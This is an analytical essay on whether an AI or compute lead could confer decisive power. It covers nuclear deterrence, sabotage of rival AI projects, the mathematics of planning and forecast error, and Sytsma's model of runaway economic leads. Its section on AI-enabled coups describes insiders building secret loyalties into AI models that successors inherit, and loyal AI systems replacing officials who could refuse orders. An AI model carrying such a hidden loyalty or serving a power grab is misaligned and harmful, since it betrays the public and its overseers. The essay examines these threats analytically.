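How many surviving weapons are too many is a political question. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 percent would devastate the United States. American policy has long put more value on limiting damage, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A president who agreed with the theorists would need to be nearly certain of destroying every weapon before striking, while one who cared mainly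 about limiting damage might be tempted to strike with much less certainty. Pimpale suggests that precise, low-yield warheads could lower the political barrier further by killing tens of thousands of people in the target country instead of tens of millions.

A large economic lead alone gives a country little power over a nuclear-armed state. By Winter-Levy's figures, the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet they can't make it do what they want on the issues it cares about most. Having nine times as many AI workers is a small advantage by comparison. To bring military dominance over North Korea, Russia or China, it would have to produce a specific weapon that removes that country's ability to retaliate.

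Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion, which depends on whether a threatened state can adapt as quickly as the threat grows. Satellite fleets and tens of thousands of interceptors take years to build, and other countries can watch the buildup. But a country could improve its analysis of images it already collects without any visible sign, so a rival might not know that its launchers had become easy to find. Such a hidden improvement is the most plausible way for the nuclear objection to fail, though leaders would still have to risk their cities on software that nobody had tested in a war.

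*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead. A state can gain a great deal of influence from such infrastructure without being able to disarm China.

### Rivals who strike first

Believing in a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if no one ever gets one. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race won't rule the world, but if AI undermines deterrence, countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

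Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would act well before that point. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would begin with spying. It might then bribe insiders or send hackers to spoil the training without leaving a trace. If that failed, it could openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at the building. A buried data center would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and saboteurs could attack it during construction. On this view, nobody gets a decisive lead because rivals wreck every project that comes close.

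The historical record gives this only modest support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program and cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built its arsenal anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It didn't, nor did it launch the preventive war that hawks had urged against the Soviet Union. The United States tolerated a Chinese bomb because attacking looked worse than the threat, and China might tolerate an American lead in AI for the same reason.

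Sabotage also depends on each side being able to see into the other's projects and disrupt them. Better security at American companies, which Aschenbrenner and Parrack want, would make this harder for rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Better security against theft could therefore make open war more likely.

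In Parrack's version of the argument, a country's advantage is millions of ordinary AI workers spread over many commercial data centers, so saboteurs would have trouble finding a target. Spoiling one training run can stop a single project that is racing toward superintelligence, but it does little to such a country. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centers that only serve customers, but those data centers could also run the military's AI workers.

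### Seizing power at home

Nuclear weapons protect a state from other states, but do little to protect it from its own leaders or companies. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. The AI would have to surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack.

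Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. Someone inside a developer could also build a secret loyalty into an AI model, which later versions would inherit as models help to train their successors. Or a few executives could keep the most powerful model to themselves and use it to gain influence until they are strong enough to act.

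A company is a more plausible threat to its own government than to the world. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast Kokotajlo was answering in 2019, agreed that a major nation might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company taking over the US government rather than fighting it, with the help of AI-assisted lobbying and "maybe some skullduggery".

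The company would face obstacles that a head of state would not. The government can arrest its managers and cut off its electricity, and many developers rent chips that the owner could withdraw. Rival developers with similar AI models could expose the plot or help to stop it. These checks weaken if one developer gets far ahead in secret, and they hardly apply if the plotter is already president and controls the army. Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the evidence is an account of how it could work and the long history of coups by people who had the army's support.

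Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their AI systems for hidden loyalties and share the most capable ones with several institutions, and that governments buy from more than one supplier. Sharing these systems conflicts with the secrecy that would protect a national lead. If the United States put all its best chips and researchers into one locked-down project, China would find the results harder to steal, but the few people in charge could more easily keep the project's abilities for themselves. If they used those abilities to seize power, they would control the American nuclear arsenal and most of the world's AI compute, but they would still face Russia's and China's submarines.

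## The argument that more compute makes a better planner, and the mathematics of error

Another version of the argument that a lead in compute brings dominance does not depend on new weapons. In this version, whoever can simulate more possible futures, faster and more accurately, will choose better actions. An actor with a large enough lead could then out-plan every rival using the soldiers, factories and money it already has.

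Chess is the best example of more compute making a better planner. A chess program plays out millions of possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to and picks the most promising move. The same program usually plays better on a faster computer. But it knows the rules exactly, sees the whole board and has one clear goal. A general or a finance minister can only guess at the rules, gets late and partial reports of the position, and has several conflicting goals. More compute helps with the search, but the argument depends on how much it also helps with learning the rules, working out the position and weighing the goals.

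### Planning an economy by computer

Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether a central planner could run an economy as well as markets do. Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case against central planning in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He thought getting the necessary facts was a bigger problem for a planner than calculating with them. The facts are scattered among millions of people, and many are local and short-lived, like a shipping agent's knowledge that a freighter is about to sail half empty. Nobody reports such facts to the capital, and they would often be out of date on arrival. Prices still let people act on them, as when the agent offers cheap freight and an exporter who has never heard of the ship takes it.

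The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967, he wrote that a computer could now solve the equations for those prices in less than a second, and called the market a computing device from before the electronic age. He admitted that some economies might have too many goods for any computer to handle. He also assumed that the equations were known, whereas Hayek had objected that nobody could write them down.

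The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had already supplied a method when he pioneered *linear programming*, which finds the best mix of activities when resources are limited. According to *Programming the USSR*, he imagined it working for the whole nation as well as for single factories. Suppose a mill has 600 meters of cotton and 400 hours of machine time. A sheet takes 3 meters and 1 hour, a towel takes 1 meter and 1 hour, and a sheet is worth twice as much as a towel. The mill could make 200 sheets before running out of cotton, or 400 towels before running out of machine time. Either plan is worth as much as 400 towels. The best plan, 100 sheets and 300 towels, is worth as much as 500.

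A national plan is the same problem with vastly more goods. The statistician Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, worked out how long it would take. The best guarantee for the fastest algorithms known at the time was a number of steps proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/ε),

where *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* is the number of limits on them, and ε is how far from perfect the answer may be. Accepting a sloppier plan saves little time, because ε appears only inside a logarithm. The number of goods matters far more. If *m* grows along with *n*, the time rises as *n*^3.5.

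The Soviet Union made about 12 million different products in 1983. In 2012, good software could solve a planning problem with that many variables in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to treat coats in the two cities as separate goods. With only 1,000 locations, the plan has 12 billion variables. Computing time grows as the number of variables to the power of 3.5, so 1,000 times as many variables take about 32 billion times as long, and one second becomes about 1,000 years. Calculating only the right prices, and leaving the rest to buyers and sellers, is just as hard.

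Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that computers were already fast enough to plan an economy. Each product uses only a few inputs directly, so a table of the inputs each product needs is almost entirely zeros. A program can estimate the required inputs, calculate the shortfalls, correct the estimate and repeat. With this method, planning for a thousand times as many goods takes only about a thousand times as long.

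Critics of the 1,000-year estimate cited Cockshott's work against it. Shalizi (2012) replied in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* that the method in Cockshott's 1990 paper solves an easier problem. It calculates what a plan needs after someone has decided how much of everything to make and how to make it. In the mill, it would show that 100 sheets and 300 towels require 600 meters of cotton and 400 hours, but it wouldn't determine how many sheets and towels to make. That objection seems right, because a planner would have to repeat Cockshott's calculation very many times to choose a plan.

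### From a thousand years to half an hour

Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that on November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that settled one of the oldest questions about linear programming. An algorithm is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the known polynomial methods for linear programming could need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the data had more digits. The new algorithm is *strongly* polynomial, so its number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

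This is a major result in mathematics, but it barely changes Shalizi's estimate. The bottleneck was how fast the computation grows with the number of goods, not the number of digits, since a planner needs only a few. "Polynomial" growth covers both *n*² and *n*^1000. In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) complains that computer scientists have long wrongly treated the word as a synonym for "efficient".

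A less celebrated piece of engineering did much more to undermine the 1,000-year figure. In September 2026, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck reported in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* that they had solved a linear program with 13.6 billion variables in 32 minutes on 76 chips. Their software improves a guess in rounds. Each round mostly multiplies a huge table by a list of numbers, and the software can skip the zeros and divide the work among many chips. It stops when the remaining errors are below about one part in a million.

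But their largest problem was much easier than planning an economy. The researchers generated it artificially, and each variable has only three entries in the table on average. It has about 2 million limits, while a plan for 12 million goods in 1,000 places would need 12 billion, one for each good in each place.

The number of variables is also a poor guide to difficulty. A shipping problem with 229 million variables took the same 32 minutes, though on only two chips. Of two heat-flow problems with 32 million variables each, one took eight hours and the software never solved the other. So 1,000 years is no longer a credible estimate, but nobody can make a better one without knowing what the table for a real economy looks like.

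The number of chips the calculation used matters more than the number of minutes it took. Georgia Tech ran it on a university cluster. If planning on this scale takes only dozens of chips, a country with a ninth of America's compute can do it too, and America's millions of other chips give it no advantage in this kind of planning.

A lead in compute could still help with harder kinds of planning. Linear programming assumes that the ten-thousandth sheet costs as much to make as the first. Real plans have many fixed costs, such as a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk that burns nearly the same fuel whether full or empty. With fixed costs, the planner has to make yes-or-no decisions. A hundred of them combine in 2^100 ways, or about 10^30, and no known method always avoids checking a large share of these combinations.

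OpenAI's other famous result of the autumn, from October, refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard yes-or-no problem of this kind, needs a running time that grows exponentially with its size. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) sets out the new bound, which still grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Recht adds that the algorithm uses exhaustive search on any problem with fewer than 10^(10^25) variables, which includes every problem anyone will ever have. Planners will keep using methods that are fast on most practical cases but have no guarantee. More compute helps these methods, though often less than proportionally, because each extra yes-or-no decision can double the work.

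Faster calculation doesn't answer Hayek's objection to central planning. Shalizi points out that factory managers lie to planners about what they have and what they can make, and that no good mathematical method deals with this. A military planner is worse off, because the enemy will spend heavily on deception. A planner also has to decide what to maximize. In the mill, somebody had to decide that a sheet was worth two towels, and a national planner needs millions of such judgments.

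Those problems are smaller for a planner with narrower goals. Shalizi accepts that planning works within a limited domain, given good data and a clear goal, and expects such domains to grow with computing power. Large companies already plan internally on a scale that would have impressed Kantorovich. A holder seeking dominance needs to know how to win a market or a war, not the value of every towel. The most serious version of the argument is therefore about forecasting what rivals, customers and armies will do, where the mathematics of error matters more than the mathematics of planning.

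### How far ahead a planner can see

Every forecast starts from measurements that are slightly wrong. In a chaotic system the difference between the forecast and reality grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. If the starting error is δ and it grows at rate λ, then after time *t* it has grown to δ*e*^(λ*t*). Setting that equal to the largest error the planner can tolerate, Δ, gives the useful horizon:

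*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose errors double every 1.5 days and the starting error is 1 percent of what the planner can tolerate. The planner can then forecast about 10 days ahead. Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds about five days, so the forecast reaches about 15 days with measurements ten times as accurate and about 20 days with measurements a hundred times as accurate.

The formula has no term for compute. More compute can reduce δ indirectly, by making better use of the measurements, and it can produce the forecast sooner. But running a million forecasts from an inaccurate starting state only gives a planner a good estimate of how uncertain the future is. It doesn't let the planner predict more days ahead.

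The most careful estimates for weather agree with the example. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days, according to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025). The idea of a roughly two-week limit goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who used an early simulator in which errors doubled every five days.

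Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that prediction is even harder than the formula implies, because small errors grow faster than large ones. An error in the position of a cloud doubles much faster than an error in the position of a storm. If the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds five days to the forecast, the second might add only two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. The total gain would then never exceed ten days, however good the instruments became. This limit is what the butterfly effect strictly means. Lorenz's calculation used very simplified equations that leave out important processes, as he later acknowledged. Newer simulations that include those processes put the limit slightly beyond two weeks.

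Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast from the best available estimate of the atmosphere and compared it with the actual weather. They then calculated which tiny changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made them, and repeated the process many times. The corrections were no larger than the usual uncertainty in such estimates, yet they reduced the mean squared error at ten days by 86 percent on average. With a longer version of the procedure, the forecasts stayed useful for about 27 days and measurably better than the uncorrected ones for 33.

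Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather that followed. The corrections were also nearly all specific to the day. Adding the average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 or 2 percent.

The corrections cut GraphCast's error at four days by 62 percent, but they cut the error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21 percent. Part of the difference may arise because Pangu-Weather can take in only half of each corrected starting state. But the corrections probably also worked partly by cancelling GraphCast's own errors. The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from a suitable starting state, but it doesn't show whether that was the true state of the atmosphere.

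Vonich and Hakim suspect that small-scale errors affect the large-scale weather less than Lorenz thought. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. AI weather models train on data that leave out small, fast motions, so they learn the average effect of those motions on the large-scale weather but not the rapid growth of errors. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances the weather 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances it 1 hour at a time showed something much closer to the butterfly effect, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

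That comparison alone could mislead, because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and each one adds some error. The researchers therefore also trained AI models on a small set of equations, where they controlled exactly what the data left out. When the models saw only the slow variables, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. Shortening the steps mostly didn't restore the butterfly effect while the small scales were still missing. This is good evidence that an AI model can be less chaotic than the system it imitates, so its stability is a poor guide to how far ahead the real system is predictable.

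An AI model that reacts too weakly to small changes can score very well on forecasts and still mislead a planner, who needs to know what would change if someone acted differently. Hassanzadeh and colleagues even trained AI models that predict past weather from the present with some skill up to 6.5 days back, whereas a physics simulator run backward fails almost at once.

Still, there is some reason to doubt these theoretical limits. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about 10^30 years of records, but AI models now do it with about 40 years' worth.

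The growth rate λ varies enormously between systems. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because errors in the positions of the planets take millions of years to grow much. Nobody has measured λ for a war or a diplomatic crisis, and it may not be one number, because some parts of a war are fairly predictable, such as how many shells a factory will make next month, and others aren't, such as whether a general will lose his nerve on a particular day.

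### Simulators with the wrong rules

Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith argued in 2014 that *model error*, meaning wrong or missing rules in the simulator, harms predictions more than an inaccurate starting state does. Their paper is named after Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position of every particle and the laws of nature, and can calculate without limit. They gave the demon two apprentices who can also calculate without limit. The senior apprentice knows the laws but measures imperfectly. The junior apprentice also measures imperfectly, and has slightly wrong laws.

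The senior apprentice can cope by running many forecasts from slightly different starting points to find out how likely each outcome is, then betting safely on those probabilities. The junior apprentice can do the same calculation but gets the wrong probabilities, with no warning that they are wrong.

The paper's example is a pond of fish. Let *x* be the population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The junior apprentice thinks that the next population is 4*x*(1 − *x*). The true rule is a blend, nine parts of that formula and one part of a slightly different one:

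next *x* = 0.9 × 4*x*(1 − *x*) + 0.1 × 3.2*x*(1 − 2*x*² + *x*³).

From any given population, the two rules never disagree by more than half a percent of the pond's capacity after one step. Start both at exactly 30 percent and apply them repeatedly:

| Step | Apprentice's forecast | True population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 34.5% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 34.7% |

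Neither a more accurate count of the fish nor a faster computer would help, because the starting count was perfect and the apprentice already has unlimited computing power.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several coauthors replied in a series of papers. They accept that the pond behaves as described, but deny that one example shows how common such behavior is. Some theorems cover systems whose behavior changes in kind when their equations change slightly, but they don't establish how fast a forecast goes wrong, which is what a forecaster cares about. Whether an error matters also depends on the question. A rule that is useless for predicting the number of fish in the pond on a particular day can still be used to estimate the daily average.

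The replies are convincing on the general point. Weather simulators have had wrong rules for clouds since the 1950s, yet their forecasts have improved for decades. But forecasters learned how much the wrong rules mattered by checking their forecasts against the weather every day. The junior apprentice's real problem is that nothing inside the calculation reveals the mistake. Simulators of war between great powers, which would matter most for a decisive advantage, have no such daily check.

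An opponent can also create model error deliberately. While a chess program can generate every legal reply, a simulator of war includes only the replies its programmers thought of. A rival who knows or guesses which replies are included can look for one that isn't. More compute lets the planner examine the included replies more thoroughly. It adds new ones only if the search can generate them, and then the simulator has to predict their effects correctly with no earlier examples of them.

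### Choosing among a million plans

A planner who compares many plans faces another source of error even if the simulator is right on average. Some plans score too high by chance and others too low, and the plan with the top score is more likely to be one that scored too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

If all the plans are equally good and each score has an independent random error that follows a bell curve, the highest score among 10 plans is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. The error grows to 3.2 standard deviations among 1,000 plans and 4.9 among a million. A planner that uses more compute to score more plans will therefore, on average, forecast a better result for the plan it picks and fall further short of that forecast.

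When plans do differ in quality, a larger search finds better ones as well as luckier ones. Let quality vary between plans with standard deviation *q*, let the errors have standard deviation *e*, and let *M* be the 1.5, 3.2 or 4.9 for the number of plans. On average the winner's true quality is above that of a typical plan by

*M* × *q*² ÷ √(*q*² + *e*²).

If *q* and *e* both equal 1, the plan that scores best out of 1,000 in the simulator has a score of about 4.6 but a true quality of half that, about 2.3.

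On the same assumptions, the formula can also show how much a ninefold lead in compute helps. The leader can test nine times as many plans, or test the same plans in nine different simulators and average the scores.

| Search | Average true quality of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1,000 plans, one simulator | 2.3 |
| 9,000 plans, one simulator | 2.7 |
| 1,000 plans, nine simulators with unrelated errors | 3.1 |
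| 1,000 plans, nine simulators that share half their error variance | 2.6 |
| 1,000 plans, a perfect simulator | 3.2 |

Considering nine times as many plans adds only 0.4. A rival with the original 1,000 plans could match that with a simulator whose errors were about a third smaller. Averaging nine simulators seems a better use of the chips, but only if their errors are unrelated. Teams that trained at the same universities and rely on the same intelligence reports will make many of the same mistakes, which more chips won't correct.

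The problem can be worse than the bell curve suggests. Suppose one plan in 10,000 triggers a bug in the simulator and gets an absurdly high score. A planner who tries 1,000 plans has about a 10 percent chance of finding the bug, while one who tries 100,000 will almost certainly find it and pick a worthless plan. Something like this may explain part of Vonich and Hakim's result, since their procedure also searched hard for whatever scored best in one AI model, and most of the gain disappeared in another.

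Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate toward the average for similar plans, with less reliable estimates moved further. In the example above, the planner would halve each plan's apparent advantage. This correction removes the disappointment, but it changes which plan the planner chooses only if some scores are more reliable than others and the planner knows which.

### How a planner can live with error

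Defenders of the argument can accept all of this mathematics, because a planner only needs to be less wrong than its rival, which has the same limits and fewer chips. In the example with 9,000 plans against 1,000, the leader would win about 65 percent of the time if the better plan always won. That is a modest advantage in a single contest, but over 25 separate contests the leader would win a majority about 94 percent of the time.

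A small planning advantage works well for a company that sets prices every day and can recover from losing some rounds. It works poorly for a first strike against a nuclear power, where there is only one contest and losing it could lead to the destruction of the attacker's cities. Such an advantage therefore supports a claim of gradual economic dominance better than one of sudden military victory.

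Planners can also avoid looking far ahead. If errors double every 1.5 days, a ten-day forecast multiplies the starting error by about 100. A planner who measures and replans every day keeps the growth between measurements to a factor of about 1.6. A faster computer helps if calculation causes the delay, but not if the planner has to wait a day for reports from the field. Replanning also works only for decisions that can be reversed, which includes an airline's fares for tomorrow but not the aircraft it ordered five years ago.

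Testing a plan in the world is the most direct way to correct wrong rules. A company can try a new design on 1 percent of its customers, and an army can fire a missile on a test range. These tests require customers and test ranges, which a rival with fewer chips may also have. Testing some plans would also reveal them. If an army tried out a surprise attack on a small part of the enemy, the rest would be warned.

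The remaining option is to choose plans that still work if the simulator is wrong. Suppose plan A scores 10 if a certain bridge survives and 0 if it doesn't, while plan B scores 8 either way. The simulator estimates a 90 percent chance that the bridge survives, so A has the higher expected score, 9 to 8. If the true chance is 50 percent, B is better, 8 to 5. Choosing B therefore loses one point on average if the simulator is right and gains three if the true chance is 50 percent.

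Compute helps find such plans, since the planner can run each candidate under thousands of different assumptions and discard the plans that fail too often. But choosing such a plan gives up some of the advantage of having the better simulator. Plan B doesn't depend on the bridge, and an experienced officer with a map might have picked it without simulating anything.

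## Economic models of whether a lead grows or fades

A small planning advantage matters more if each success leaves the planner better equipped for the next contest. A company that sets better prices can spend the extra profit on chips, which may help it set even better prices. But if rivals copy its methods faster than the profits build up, the lead fades. Economists can model both effects with equations and work out which is stronger under given assumptions.

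Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, has made the most detailed attempt to model whether a lead grows or fades. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) models two economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can do any job a person can. Sytsma examines when an early lead becomes a decisive economic advantage, one that reinforces itself until the follower can't restore the balance. He leaves open whether such a lead would bring military or political power.

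### The equations

Sytsma's economic model tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower:

- technology, Δx: how good their AI is
- deployment, Δz: how much work they have AI do
- hardware, Δh: the chips, data centers and power available to run it
- capital, Δκ: other machines, buildings and equipment.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gap in income per person is

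Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz),

where α is capital's share of income, set at 0.3. The other equations give each gap's rate of change per year:

technology: φ + λ₁Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

deployment: ξ + λ₂Δz + ρΔx − τ × (the amount by which Δz exceeds Δh, if any)

hardware: ψ + λ₃Δh + μΔy

capital: δ(Δy − Δκ).

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. If λ₁ is −0.14, the technology gap halves every five years as the follower copies the leader. If λ₁ is positive, the gap grows because better AI speeds up the leader's AI research by more than copying helps the follower.

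The remaining terms connect the gaps. Wide use of AI produces data that improve it (β), and better AI is used more widely (ρ). A hardware shortage limits deployment (τ), and a richer economy can buy more hardware (μ). The capital equation applies only when investment is slow, at a speed set by the depreciation rate δ. When investment is fast, capital adjusts at once and magnifies the income gap.

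### Two routes to runaway dominance

Once the head start is over, the outcome depends on the coefficients. With plenty of hardware, the lead fades only if

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

In words, the gaps must tend to close overall, and the forces closing them must be stronger than the feedback loop in which deployment improves technology and better technology increases deployment.

Self-improving AI, represented by a positive λ₁, is one route to runaway dominance. Sytsma always makes λ₂ negative, so a positive λ₁ makes the product λ₁λ₂ negative. The second condition then fails, however weak the other links are.

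A lead can also keep growing without self-improvement. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, each gap would close on its own, but the lead grows if the loop's strength, βρ, exceeds λ₁λ₂, which is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, the loop's strength is 0.01 and the lead fades. When both are 0.3, it is 0.09 and the lead grows, which Sytsma calls a development flywheel.

A hardware shortage stops the flywheel, because a leader can't learn from AI systems it has no chips to run. The loop can then pass through investment instead: income buys hardware, hardware allows more deployment, deployment improves the technology, and better technology raises income. With fast investment, this loop wins if

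βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ).

Sytsma's range for μ runs from 0.003 to 0.1, chosen to correspond to spending between 0.3 and 10 percent of a year's output on AI infrastructure, with wartime mobilization at the top. World spending is almost 1 percent of output in 2026. If the US share of that spending matches its share of new compute, the United States spends roughly 3 percent of its own output, which corresponds to a μ of 0.03. With λ₁ at −0.15 and λ₃ at −0.2, the loop then needs a β above 0.85, near the top of Sytsma's range of 0 to 1. Raising μ to 0.1 lowers that threshold to 0.15. Dominance through reinvestment therefore looks much more plausible in an all-out race than at the 2026 level of spending.

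Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap. When hardware is plentiful, it doesn't change whether the gap grows.

### A number for self-improvement

Sytsma lets λ₁ range from −0.30 to 0.50. The negative end comes from studies of how fast research loses its value, typically around 15 percent a year. The positive end has no historical precedent, so Sytsma builds it from an estimate of what would happen if AI took over AI research:

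0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53 a year.

The 1.4 is the recent pace of software progress, equivalent to doubling compute every six months (ln 2 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.4). Automated research makes this progress four times as fast, which adds three times the current pace. Half of the progress matters for the quality of AI across the economy, and the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after copying. Sytsma rounds the result down to 0.5.

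The assumption that a quarter survives copying is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If only a twentieth survived, the result would be about 0.11. The speed-up is also uncertain, and the forecast Sytsma uses gives a range of three to six, which would put the result between 0.35 and 0.88.

The estimate also doesn't match how it is used. The calculation shows that the technology gap would widen by about half a unit a year, but the equations multiply λ₁ by the gap's current size. The two agree when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. When the gap is 4, the equations widen it by 2 units a year, four times as fast as the estimate supports. The top of the range therefore exaggerates how quickly a large lead grows.

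With λ₁ at 0.5 and no other links, the gap doubles every 1.4 years. The gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so each doubling squares that ratio. A leader that starts twice as good is 4 times as good after 1.4 years, 16 times after 2.8 and 256 times after about four. Sytsma acknowledges that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap could stop growing once it was very large.

### Four scenarios and 4,000 runs

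Sytsma first models four scenarios with the same six-month head start. In the "scaling wall", every advantage decays quickly and the two economies return to parity. In the "intelligence explosion", self-improvement makes them diverge rapidly. The development flywheel produces a similar income gap over 20 years without self-improvement, but it requires β and ρ to be 0.9.

In the fourth scenario, the "stable gap", the lead lasts but stays limited. The deployment loop is strong enough to run away if hardware is plentiful (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, against 0.0225 for the closing forces), but a chip shortage restrains it, which protects the follower. The investment loop has a strength of only 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, below its threshold of 0.015.

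Sytsma then runs the equations 4,000 times, drawing the uncertain coefficients at random from their ranges. That gives 500 runs for each combination of head start and speed of investment. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome after 20 years.

| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
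| 3 months | slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

A hundredfold gap after 20 years requires the leader to outgrow the follower by about 26 percent a year. In the middle group, leads count as growing under Sytsma's test, but after 20 years the leader's income is on average only about 1.3 times the follower's.

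A longer head start makes the final gap larger but barely changes how often the lead fades, because whether a gap grows depends on the equations' coefficients. The head start mostly sets the gap's initial size.

Altogether, 2,024 runs, or 51 percent, reached the hundredfold gap. Of these, 1,942 included self-improving AI. The investment loop drove 80 of the other 82, and the flywheel drove only 2, because growing deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage. A shorter article by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it.

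### Why 51 percent is not a probability

The 51 percent result depends on the ranges Sytsma chose. Every value of λ₁ between −0.30 and 0.50 was equally likely, and five-eighths of that range is positive. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore had self-improving AI by assumption, and all of them were bound to diverge.

Roughly 78 percent of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500. If the chance that self-improvement outruns copying were only 10 percent, and Sytsma's other ranges stayed the same, about 13 percent of runs would reach the gap. Nearly all the difference between 13 and 51 percent comes from one coefficient that nobody has measured.

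The other ranges have the same problem. Sytsma says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent, and lets each run from 0 to 1 to avoid ruling anything out. That is reasonable for exploring what could happen, but it gives strong links as much weight as weak ones. With λ₁ and λ₂ both at −0.2, 83 percent of random pairs of β and ρ would be strong enough for a flywheel if hardware were plentiful. Sytsma also draws every coefficient independently, although an economy that learns a lot from deployment might also leak a lot.

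The runs are better evidence about mechanisms. They show that a lead can keep growing without self-improving AI, though this usually requires the investment loop. They don't show how likely either route is.

### What the follower can do

Sytsma also tests what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income reaches five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and makes its hardware harder to expand. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each response prevents within the 20 years.

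| Response | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial: weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Denial: medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Denial: strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment: weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Containment: medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Containment: strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

The policies do poorly against self-improving AI partly because Sytsma assumed their effects would be small. Strong denial subtracts 0.06 from λ₁, which can be as high as 0.5, so it rarely makes λ₁ negative. Nobody has estimated how much a real policy would subtract.

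Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The runs support this for self-improving AI, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it starts early. Without self-improvement, force seems to matter more. Moving from weak to strong denial at the same fivefold gap triples the success rate, and the starting date makes little difference to the results of strong denial as long as it is fairly early.

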